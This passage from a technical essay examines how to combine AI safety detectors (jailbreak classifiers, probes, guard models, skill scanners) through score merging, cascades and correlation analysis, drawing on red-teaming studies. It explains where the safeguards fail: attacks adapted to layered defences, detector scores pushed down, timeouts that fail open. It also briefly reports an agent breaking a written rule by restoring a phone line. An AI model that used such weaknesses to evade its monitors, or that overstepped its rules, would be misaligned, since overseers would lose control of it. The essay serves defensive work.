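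| System | Model guarded | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
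| Probe, then probe and classifier merged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Simple arithmetic can reconstruct the compute saving. In the third system, the small classifier read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. If one reading takes 1 unit of compute for the larger classifier and about 0.33 for the small one, the average exchange took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold saving over the second system, but a factor of three came from a more efficient updated classifier rather than from the cascade.

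Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. That rate is lower than the 0.38% that an earlier paper on Anthropic's classifiers reported, but slightly higher than the rates for the second and third systems. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is not a false-alarm rate.

### Why averaging works here

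The probe and the classifier meet the conditions for merging because they are meant to detect the same event in the same exchange, and Anthropic tested them together on the same attacks and harmless conversations. They were also trained on the same kind of data, and both output logits, which suit a weighted sum. The logits don't have to be calibrated probabilities, because the threshold is set on the merged score.

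The probe's share of the influence may not be 55%, because it also depends on how widely each detector's logits vary. The weights suit only these two models, and Anthropic would have to check them again after retraining either one.

Averaging keeps evidence that a plain cascade discards. If the probe's score is +4 and the classifier's is −3, the merged logit is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85. A cascade in which the classifier made the final decision would use only the −3.

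For each merged pair, Cunningham and colleagues picked the weight that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, then reported results on that same test set. This makes every pair look better than it is, though probably only a little, since they tuned only one weight per pair and equal weights did almost as well when merging the probe with the Haiku classifier.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) avoids the problem in a test of jailbreak detection for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Its method merges a score based on the prompt with a score based on the response. It tries 99 weights, each with many thresholds, using only validation data. It keeps only the pairs of weight and threshold that no other pair beats on both misses and false alarms.

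Calibrating on WildChat also has a limit, because detectors with equal false-alarm rates for ordinary users can have different rates for scientists. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of WildChat conversations.

### What the red-teaming shows

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the newest system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

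This is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems reliably. If the newest system were only as strong as the first, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as strong as the third, that chance would be about 48%. Both percentages treat attempts as independent, which is a simplification. There is therefore strong evidence that merging a probe with a classifier made the system much cheaper to run, but little evidence that it made the system harder to break than the cascade before it.

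Before testing the third system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants more guidance. It designed the systems, ran the red-teaming programme and scored the results itself. Experts outside the programme did find methods that worked on all the questions against the third system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

### Replacing the score instead of averaging it

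Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade at Google DeepMind that doesn't merge scores. It looks for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. The probe has two thresholds:

- At or below the lower one, the system allows the prompt.
- At or above the upper one, it blocks the prompt.
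- In between, a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt, and its verdict replaces the probe's.

This is verdict composition in stages. It suits a language model that returns only a verdict, since there is no second score to average.

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of data and tested them on prompts from different sources. They measured a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, and Flash had 2.04%. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either one alone. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. However, the margins of error are wide and overlap for most of the settings.

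The cascade can outperform Flash alone because the two detectors are better at catching different attacks. On prompts altered with known jailbreak methods, the probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model had disguised, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Sending more prompts to Flash therefore helped only up to a point, after which the cascade's error rose.

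Kramár and colleagues also tried sending Flash every prompt whose probe score fell within a fixed distance of the threshold. They call this simple but suboptimal, because it ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly blocking an ordinary request is ten times as bad as missing an attack, the system should require much stronger evidence to block a prompt without consulting Flash than to allow it without consulting Flash.

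Google has deployed probes for Gemini that draw on this work, but the cascade figures come from tests on collected prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### GuardChain

GuardChain is a cascade that Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, designed to avoid running a neural network on every prompt. It has three stages:

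1. Regular expressions look for phrases and symbols typical of attacks.
2. LightGBM, a collection of decision trees, scores the remaining prompts from 0 to 1, mostly by which words and letter sequences they contain. Above 0.65 it blocks, and below 0.35 it allows.
3. Mamba, a small neural language model that runs on a graphics processor, decides the prompts in between.

Majhi and colleagues argue for this design partly because only 23% of errors overlapped between Mamba and an SVM, another classifier based on word counts. This is weaker support than it seems, because each was wrong on about 4% of prompts, and the overlap would be only 2–4% if their errors were independent. The overlap was also measured with the SVM, while the main tests of the cascade use LightGBM.

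The table gives F1 scores on three test sets. The unfamiliar attacks come from five collections that were not in LightGBM's training data for that test.

| Variant | Familiar attacks | Disguised attacks | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| Patterns, then LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.435 |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.573 |

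The full cascade never did better than the better of its two classifiers, LightGBM and Mamba, and on familiar attacks it did worse than both. Most of that loss arose before Mamba was used, so it must have come from the patterns, which settled 18% of the prompts, or from using a different cut-off for LightGBM. Mamba could correct little of it because only 1.9% of the prompts reached it. The cascade was also slower than Mamba alone, taking 33 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24. Its advantage is that it mostly runs on cheaper hardware.

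Of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks, the patterns and LightGBM caught 889, and adding Mamba caught another 397. The other 1,910 got through, many because LightGBM scored them too low to send on to Mamba, which caught about 97% of the attacks when run alone. Even when two detectors make different errors, the second can correct the first in a cascade only where the first gives an uncertain score.

However, Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the test set's 100 harmless prompts, while the full cascade flagged 7. With so few harmless prompts, F1 barely reflects this difference, and a detector that flagged everything would score 0.985, slightly more than Mamba. Majhi and colleagues also used one trained version of Mamba for all three tests, so it may have been trained on prompts from the collections they kept from LightGBM. Those collections made a large difference for Gemma-2B, another model they trained,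 which scored 0.795 on these attacks without them in its training data and 0.997 with them.

### One band doesn't fit every model

GuardChain treats scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as uncertain, a band centered on 0.5. But LightGBM's best threshold on the familiar attacks was 0.33, which is below that band. At that threshold, LightGBM alone would classify a prompt scored 0.34 as an attack, while GuardChain lets it through without sending it to Mamba. GuardChain does send a prompt scored 0.60 for a second check, although that score is far above LightGBM's threshold.

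Elsewhere, Majhi and colleagues describe the band as centred on the classifier's own threshold, but that doesn't solve the problem if the width stays fixed. For toxic language, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, so a band extending 0.15 on each side runs from 0 to 0.30. They report that GuardChain sent 99.5% of the toxicity samples to the next stage, and they recommend a separate band for each task.

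Other detectors have the same problem with default thresholds. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on a mixture of benchmarks. One, called Jev, missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard missed more than 90% at their defaults. A band around those defaults would help only if many of the missed attacks scored just below them.

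Widening the band catches more of the first detector's mistakes, but at a price. With GuardChain's band at 0.05 on each side instead of 0.15, F1 on unfamiliar attacks was 0.478 instead of 0.573, and the other two results hardly changed. In a separate test on disguised attacks, Majhi and colleagues widened the band from 0.05 to 0.35 on each side. F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.65, while the share of prompts sent to Mamba rose from 4% to 34%. (LightGBM alone also scored only 0.35 in that test, compared with 0.948 in the main results. It may have trained on different data, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.)

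### Merging against separate verdicts

These tests don't show whether an operator should merge scores or combine verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues compared merged scores with single detectors, and Kramár and colleagues did the same for a cascade of verdicts. Gosmar and Dahl compared several rules for combining verdicts but didn't test an average. No published test seems to apply both approaches to the same safety detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

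Combining more detectors doesn't reliably help. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested groups of language models as judges of prompt attacks. Many groups did worse than their best member, and larger groups were more likely to do so. An operator should therefore compare any combination with its best single detector, not the average one.

Merged scores and cascades can also work together. Hasan and colleagues merge three scores in Sentra-Guard, but they send a prompt to a human reviewer if the detectors disagree or the merged score is close to the threshold. The disagreement check can catch a strong alarm from one detector that merging has diluted.

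For A and B, the company could run the missing comparison itself. It would need a set of labelled jailbreaks and a set of harmless messages, with both detectors' scores for each message. It could use some of these messages to set the any-alarm rule, the cascade and the average so that each refuses the same share of harmless messages. It could then count how many jailbreaks each one catches in the remaining messages.

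## How much does another detector add if they miss the same inputs?

Jailbreak classifier A misses 200 of the company's 1,000 daily jailbreaks, and probe B misses 300. If their misses are independent, 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of jailbreaks get past both detectors, so the any-alarm rule lets 60 a day through. But a jailbreak that gets past A may be hard for any detector to recognise, and then B is more likely to miss it too.

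For two detectors that read the same inputs,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation: r is the gap between the joint rate and p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For A and B the square root is 0.183.

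| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Jailbreaks let through a day | Extra jailbreaks B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 60 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 106 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 152 | 48 |
| 0.76 | 20% | 200 | 0 |

B still helps at a correlation of 0.5, but it catches only about a third as many extra jailbreaks as you'd expect from multiplying the two miss rates. The correlation can't go above 0.76 here, because A and B can't both miss more than the 20% of jailbreaks that A misses, and at 0.76 B catches none of that 20%.

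When the misses overlap, B also refuses more harmless messages for each extra jailbreak it catches. If the false alarms of A and B are independent, adding B means refusing another 9,890 harmless messages a day. That is about 70 for each extra jailbreak caught if the misses are independent, and about 200 if they have a correlation of 0.5. A alone refuses about 12.5 for each jailbreak it catches. If the false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, B adds only about 4,900 refusals a day, because A already refuses many of the harmless messages that B flags.

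### Why misses overlap

One reason is a weakness that both detectors share. Engineers who design protective barriers call this a common cause, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for it:

P(both fail) ≈ c + (1 − c) × q₁q₂

Here c is the chance that the common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates when it doesn't occur. Suppose one jailbreak in ten is in a language that neither A nor B can handle. If their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, A misses 11% of the other jailbreaks and B misses 22%. Then 12.2% of all jailbreaks get past both detectors, or 122 a day, and 100 of those are in that language. Improving both detectors on the languages they already handle can't bring the total below 100.

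A shared weakness matters even more when the detectors are good. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their misses were independent. If a common cause also defeats both on 0.5% of attacks, they together miss 0.51%, about fifty times as many.

Detectors can also miss the same inputs without sharing a specific weakness, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all jailbreaks are easy to detect and half are hard. A misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while B misses 10% and 50%. If their misses are independent within each half, 0.5% of the easy jailbreaks and 17.5% of the hard ones get past both detectors. That averages 9%, compared with the 6% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates of 20% and 30%.

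### Seven safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested how much the failures of seven safeguards overlap. They placed the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated most of the work on Llama-2-7B-chat, from the same year. They used 100 harmful requests ("behaviours") from a public benchmark and an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard, because attackers adapt to the defences they face. They ran the attack on each request with three different random seeds, making 300 attempts per safeguard.

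The table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column shows refusals on 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones. A prompt counts as refused if a safeguard blocked it or the model itself refused.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
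| Token-anomaly check | Blocks text with odd surface features | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's early activations | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the reply | 3% | 26% |
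| All seven together | | 2% | 83% |

The guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding the other six lowered successful attacks from 9 in 300 to 7 in 300, a difference that could easily be chance, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

But the guard model's result depended on the attack. It made little difference to a second automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts and succeeded in 19% of attempts with the guard model and 22% with no safeguard. This comparison may understate the guard model's effect, because attacks on a safeguard were given more search than attacks on the bare model. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the first attack, let only 7% of the second attack's attempts succeed. An operator who dropped it after the first test would have lost the best defence against the second.

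### Three meanings of "fail together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Shared vulnerability by behaviour. The attack adapts to each safeguard separately, and the researchers check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both. The prompts themselves differ.
- Shared failure on one input. Both safeguards read the same prompt. This is the quantity in the formula for A and B.
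- Failure of the assembled stack. The attack adapts to all the safeguards working together, which is what an operator's system actually faces.

None of these can substitute for another. Two safeguards may both be vulnerable on the same request, but only to different prompts, so each would block the prompt that gets past the other.

Vulnerability by behaviour had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard model. These may not be evidence of shared blind spots, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

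So the safeguards didn't fail independently, but the test gives no reason to attribute this to any particular pairing. Much of the overlap in their failures came from the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation across the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. The guard blocks nearly everything, which leaves too few failures to correlate with those of the other safeguards, so the low correlations don't show that it complements them especially well.

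To test whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each one the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1, both with each other and with those of the unprotected model. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The high correlations show that the four safeguards blocked almost nothing at these thresholds, regardless of how similar their mechanisms are.

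A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet almost the same attacks succeeded as on the unprotected model (a correlation of 0.965). Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. An operator can find this out only by also running the attacks with no safeguard.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 57% of the time against the six safeguards other than the guard model combined, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. An operator who had tested each safeguard separately might have predicted that the attack would succeed only on the requests where it beat all six, which is 47%. Combining the safeguards therefore reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18.

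Alotaibi and Ahmed also combined detectors into four pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger member. For example, 67% of attacks were predicted to succeed against the two probes together, but 75% did.

They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. The attack has a random element, so a request that succeeds in one run can fail in the next. With no safeguard, each run succeeded on 74% of requests and successive runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, two such runs both succeed on

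0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore seem to reduce successful attacks from 74% to 67%, the same figure as the prediction for the two probes.

The predictions for harmless prompts were also too optimistic. The second column of figures comes from 400 prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Harmless prompts refused | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
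|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 8% | 16% |
| Predicted from separate tests of the seven safeguards | 60% | 90% |
| If the seven refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| Measured with all seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% consists of the matched prompts that at least one safeguard refused in its own test. When combined, the safeguards refused all of those prompts and 23 more that none had refused alone.

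These extra refusals arise because two of the seven safeguards change the model's input instead of just blocking requests. The refusal prompt makes the model's instructions stricter, and the perturbation vote changes the text of the request. A model might answer a question when only one of these changes is made, but refuse when both are. Records of the separate tests wouldn't show this.

A and B only read a message, so the company can run them separately on the same messages and work out exactly what the any-alarm rule would have refused. It couldn't do that if it also added cautious instructions to the chatbot. The secret-key matcher E could cause the same problem if it redacts a key before A reads the message, because A's score may depend on the redacted text.

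These effects may differ in size on current systems. Both models have only 7 billion parameters, and the tests covered single messages, not longer conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly defended model because they needed enough failures to measure how much they overlap. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards, and the three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide to judge any pair against. The six-safeguard stack again did worse than predicted, with 6% of attacks succeeding instead of 1%.

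### When alarms overlap, and when they don't

Measuring misses requires labelled attacks. Counting how often several detectors' alarms agree on the same items is much easier, but the counts are harder to interpret.

In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) ran two code analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, on programs that language models had written. Bandit flagged 515 programs. Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others, so it added nothing under the any-alarm rule. A rule that required both to fire would have dropped 152 of Bandit's alarms.

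The two reviewers then read 90 programs from six kinds of task in which neither analyser had raised an alarm. They judged that 24 of them had security flaws. Fourteen of those had the same flaw, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser. Both analysers gave the same wrong result on these 14 programs because neither detected cross-site scripting.

At the other extreme, *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found very little overlap between three scanners of agent skills. VirusTotal checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and permissions are dangerous. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills examined. Of those 35,600, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and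 468 skills were flagged by all three.

The registry's automated review rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, the static analyser 26 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no alarm from any scanner. At most 34 of the 206 therefore had two or more alarms, so a two-of-three rule would have missed at least 172. The "malicious" label came from a language model with access to the scanners' results, so it isn't an independent check. But the scanners look for different things, so a lack of agreement between them is weak evidence that an alarm is wrong.

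Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, studied four checks on 456 recorded runs of an AI agent that handled telecom support, a case between these extremes. The outcome check is the benchmark's test of whether the agent reached the right result. The rule check looks for breaches of 19 written rules, and the support check looks for actions and claims that the agent's own readings don't justify. The monitor is a classifier trained to predict from a run's early steps whether the run will fail the outcome check. The correlations in the last column come from applying the formula for joint rates to Huang's counts.

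| Pair of checks | Runs both flagged | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and support | 102 | 87 | 0.18 |
| Rules and monitor | 131 | 136 | −0.05 |
| Rules and outcome | 178 | 171 | 0.07 |
| Support and monitor | 30 | 47 | −0.17 |
| Support and outcome | 46 | 59 | −0.13 |
| Monitor and outcome | 161 | 93 | 0.61 |

The one large correlation is between the outcome check and the monitor, which learned from the outcome check's labels. Huang counts sources that share labels as a single source. The outcome check and the monitor also missed the same kind of breach. In 30 runs, the agent broke the rules by restoring a phone line after seeing that its contract had ended. The outcome check passed 22 of these runs, and the monitor detected none of the 30 breaches. After Huang retrained the monitor on that rule, it detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

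The rule check flagged 95 runs that no other check flagged, the outcome check 7, the monitor 6 and the support check 5. Huang concludes that the checks are neither interchangeable nor independent, so adding up their alarms would be misleading. The sample is small, with four attempts at each task, and Huang used simplified versions of some checks.

### What agreement is worth

Correlation limits how much an operator gains by adding votes. If n equally good judges make errors with an average correlation of r, averaging their verdicts reduces noise only as much as

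n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when independence would predict fewer than one.

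The same problem affects the company's confidence when both A and B fire. The middle column of the table repeats the earlier figures for independent detectors. The last column is based on a correlation of 0.5 between the detectors, both among jailbreaks and among harmless messages.

| Result | Chance of a jailbreak if independent | Chance with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 85% | 11% |
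| Only A fires | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Only B fires | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Both silent | 0.006% | 0.015% |

With a correlation of 0.5, A and B raise about 5,000 false alarms together each day instead of 100, so B's agreement adds little to the 7.4% chance of a jailbreak that A's alarm gives by itself. If only the misses were correlated, the chance after both alarms would still be 87%. How strongly two alarms indicate a jailbreak therefore depends mostly on how often both detectors flag the same harmless message, which the company can measure without labelled jailbreaks.

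When several detectors all fail to flag an input, their agreement may be almost no evidence that the input is safe, and labelled attacks are needed to tell how much evidence it is. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test of standard analysis tools on 90 flaws in AI-written code, each proved to exist by a mathematical solver. Together, the tools flagged only two of the 90 programs, both because of a risky function other than the proven flaw. If the tools had all passed a program, a developer would have learned almost nothing about whether it had this kind of flaw.

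Even when every detector can correctly rate an input clean, a company may still need to block it. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, searched skills from the same registry as Koc and colleagues. They found 705 that all three scanners and the registry's review had rated clean, but that contain instructions for an agent to do something many companies forbid, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes software to control such actions, and one publisher accounts for 506 of the 705 skills. Of the 100 they checked by hand, 92 contained such an instruction, and none of those 92 showed signs of malicious intent. The scanners checked for malicious or risky skills and had no information about what a particular company allows its agents to do.

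## How should the combined rule be built, recorded and checked?

The company can now replace the any-alarm rule with one that takes near misses into account. The new rule groups detectors by the event they look for, merges scores only within a group, gets one verdict from each group and then combines the verdicts. A and B form the jailbreak group, because they look for the same event and the company has run both on the same labelled messages. C, D and E are each in a group of their own.

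*MAS-Guard* (2026) uses a similar outer structure to protect AI agents. Each detector declares which events it applies to, such as a user's message or a tool's result. The applicable detectors run in parallel and return verdicts in a shared format, and a single enforcement step acts on them. Declaring the events in advance avoids unnecessary model calls and helps the checkpoint distinguish a detector that did not apply from one that ran and raised no alarm.

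### The complete rule

Suppose the company fits a logistic regression to its labelled messages and gets this log likelihood ratio for a jailbreak:

L = 2.5 + ln(A / (1 − A)) + 0.7 × B

The pirate message scored 0.80 on A and 1.2 on B, so L = 2.5 + 1.39 + 0.84 = 4.73, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 113. If 1 in 1,000 messages is a jailbreak, this message has a 10% chance of being one. Multiplying the two detectors' separate ratios gave 38%, which was too high because, we now suppose, A and B tend to give high scores to the same harmless messages.

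The penalties are the same as before: 50 for letting a jailbreak through, 1 for refusing a harmless request and 0.2 for a review, with a reviewer who is always right. If P is the chance of a jailbreak, review has a lower expected penalty than allowing when 50P is above 0.2, or P is above 0.4%. It has a lower expected penalty than blocking when 1 − P is above 0.2, or P is below 80%. The jailbreak group's cut-offs are therefore 0.4% and 80%.

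```
run all five detectors on the original message

L = 2.5 + ln(A / (1 - A)) + 0.7 * B
P = exp(L) / (exp(L) + 999)

jailbreak group: block if P >= 0.80, review if P >= 0.004, else allow
C:               block if score >= 0.90, else allow
D:               block if grade >= 6, review if grade >= 4, else allow
E:               redact if a key matches, else allow

if any verdict is block: block
else: apply every review and redaction requested, or allow if none
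save every detector's record, the group verdicts and the final verdict
```

For the pirate message, the jailbreak group returns "review" and the other three return "allow", so the checkpoint holds the message for a reviewer. The any-alarm rule would have blocked it. The two rules can differ in other ways too, as these messages show (C, D and E are silent on all of them):

| A | B | Any-alarm rule | Chance of a jailbreak | New rule |
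|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2 | Block | 10% | Review |
| 0.69 | 1.4 | Allow | 6.7% | Review |
| 0.71 | −4 | Block | 0.2% | Allow |
| 0.97 | 3.5 | Block | 82% | Block |

In the third row, B's very low score outweighs a narrow alarm from A, which is a risk if attackers learn to push B's score down. The company could require at least a review whenever A or B fires, though this would lengthen the review queue.

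The company also needs a plan for timeouts. Because it fitted A and B together, it can't simply delete B's term when B fails. It should fit separate formulas for A alone and B alone in advance. If both A and B fail, or if C, D or E fails, the checkpoint should fail open or closed, as the company has chosen.

### What would bring the block back

The pirate message goes to review because the loss assigned to a review is lower than the expected loss from blocking the message, which is about 0.90. Blocking becomes the better choice once the loss for a review exceeds that value. The table shows how the cut-offs move as the loss for a review increases.

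| Cost of a review | Allow below | Block from | Pirate message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 80% | Review |
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% | Review |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 20% | Review |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 5% | Block |

If a review costs more than about 0.98, it is never the cheapest option, and the two cut-offs meet at about 2%. If 15,000 messages a day fell between the cut-offs and each took two minutes to read, reading them would take 500 hours a day. A company with too few reviewers for that could use the same calculation and raise the assumed cost of a review until the queue fits its staff.

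Raising the harm assigned to a jailbreak can restore the block only if reviewers sometimes make mistakes, because a reviewer who is always right stops the jailbreak too. With the harm at 50, blocking the pirate message has a lower expected loss than reviewing it if reviewers let through more than about 14% of jailbreaks. With the harm at 500, that threshold falls to about 1.4%.

### What each detector should record

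Somebody who later asks why the checkpoint held the pirate message needs more than five scores. Here is what A and D might record:

| Field | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Target event | Jailbreak attempt | Harmful content, by severity |
| Scale type | 0 to 1, uncalibrated, higher is worse | Ordered grades 0, 2, 4, 6, higher is worse |
| Raw score | 0.80 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 4 for review, 6 for block |
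| Where the threshold came from | 1% false alarms on the company's own harmless messages | The company's reading of the grade definitions |
| Model version | Exact release | Exact release |
| Verdict | Fires | Allow |
| Reason | Score at or above threshold | Grade below 4 |
| Failure state | None | None |

A's verdict no longer affects the decision, but the company can use it to compare the new rule with the old one. The jailbreak group also needs a record of the probability, the formula version and the costs used to set the cut-offs.

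Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* documents a similar record. When Mistral's service blocks a request, it returns the model's name and, for each category, the score, the threshold and whether the score violated it. The documented response for an allowed request omits the thresholds and the model's name, so operators who want them have to save them separately. Operators can also switch off a category by setting its threshold to 1, but the record then shows "violated: false", just as it does when a category is checked and passes. A separate field for "switched off" would distinguish the two cases.

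The source of the threshold matters because default thresholds are set using someone else's data. Mistral chose its defaults to perform best on an internal test set. It reports that precision (the share of alarms that are right) on that set ranged from 0.8 to 1.0 across policies, and detection from 0.7 to 1.0. It recommends that operators with other goals, such as fewer false alarms, use the raw scores and set their own thresholds.

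The record also needs a separate field for detector failures. DataRobot's *Moderations guardrails* describes software that waits ten seconds for each detector by default and then lets the content through. An operator who logged only the outcome would count a timeout as an approval.

### Why the log needs the raw outputs

The individual detectors' scores can't be recovered from a combined score. The pirate message's 4.73 could also have come from a 0.50 on A, which is even odds, and a 3.2 on B, which is close to certain. If B later turned out to be faulty, the company would want to find messages whose totals came mostly from B, but it couldn't identify them from a log of totals alone.

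A combined score also changes meaning when someone adjusts its components. Moderation API, a content moderation service, computes a single severity score from 0 to 1 for each request. According to Moderation API, the thresholds for individual policies affect that score, so a 0.6 from before a threshold change may not be comparable with a 0.6 from after.

If the company stores raw outputs, it can test a new rule on old traffic without rerunning the detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026) did this for tools that check whether citations are real. Using stored confidence scores, it found that moving the threshold from 0.5 to its best value raised F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points for seven of eight tools. It also compared ways of counting twelve votes. Flagging a citation when any voter objected caught 99.5% of bad citations but also flagged 88.1% of good ones. Requiring at least seven objections caught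 77.9% of bad citations and flagged 19.1% of good ones.

Such a replay only works if the log is complete. API7's gateway stops at the first detector that blocks, so the later ones produce no score. Temporal's moderation recipe skips the fixed rules when Claude has already chosen "block". The company then can't tell from the log whether the rules would have caught the same text, which it would need to know before replacing Claude with a cheaper model.

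The company can't work out from raw scores alone what a new detector would have done, though, because it would have to run the detector on the messages. API7's log leaves out the text it screened, which protects users. The company should therefore keep a separate test set of messages it has permission to store.

### Three checks that need no labels

The first check changes a detector's scale. The company replaces B's logits with probabilities, changes B's own threshold from 1.5 to 0.8176, and has the formula convert the probabilities back to logits. Every verdict should stay the same. Rounding can change a verdict. For example, a logit of 1.49 is below B's threshold, but if the score and the threshold are both converted to probabilities and rounded to two decimals, both become 0.82 and B fires. A failure can also reveal forgotten code, perhaps a dashboard alert, that still reads B's score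 on the old scale.

The company should also shuffle the order of the detectors and confirm that verdicts, redactions and reviews don't change. If they do, one detector may be altering the message before another reads it, or the software may be stopping early. Some rules depend on order by design, such as Moderation API's content rules, where the first match decides. The test should keep those in order and shuffle everything else.

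For the third check, the company takes logged messages, raises one score at a time and confirms that the verdict never becomes milder. The formula for A and B passes because both weights are positive. But when two detectors overlap heavily, logistic regression can give one of them a negative weight, and a stronger alarm from that detector would then make a message look safer. Requiring weights of zero or more prevents this, usually with little loss of accuracy if the negative weight came only from noise. A detector that gives high scores to good content will also fail the check unless someone has reversed its scale.

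### What each detector contributes

The company can measure a detector's contribution by removing it and counting the decisions that change. This is easy under an any-alarm rule. Guida and colleagues note that switching off one of their gates only removes it from the list of things that can block.

To remove B from a merged group, the company has to use the formula fitted for A alone. Setting B's score to 0 doesn't remove B, because 0 is a fairly high score for a harmless message. If B scored a message at −4, changing that score to 0 would multiply the likelihood ratio by about 16.

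The table shows the daily loss from jailbreaks, refusals and reviews, using only A's and B's alarms. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both on jailbreaks and on harmless messages.

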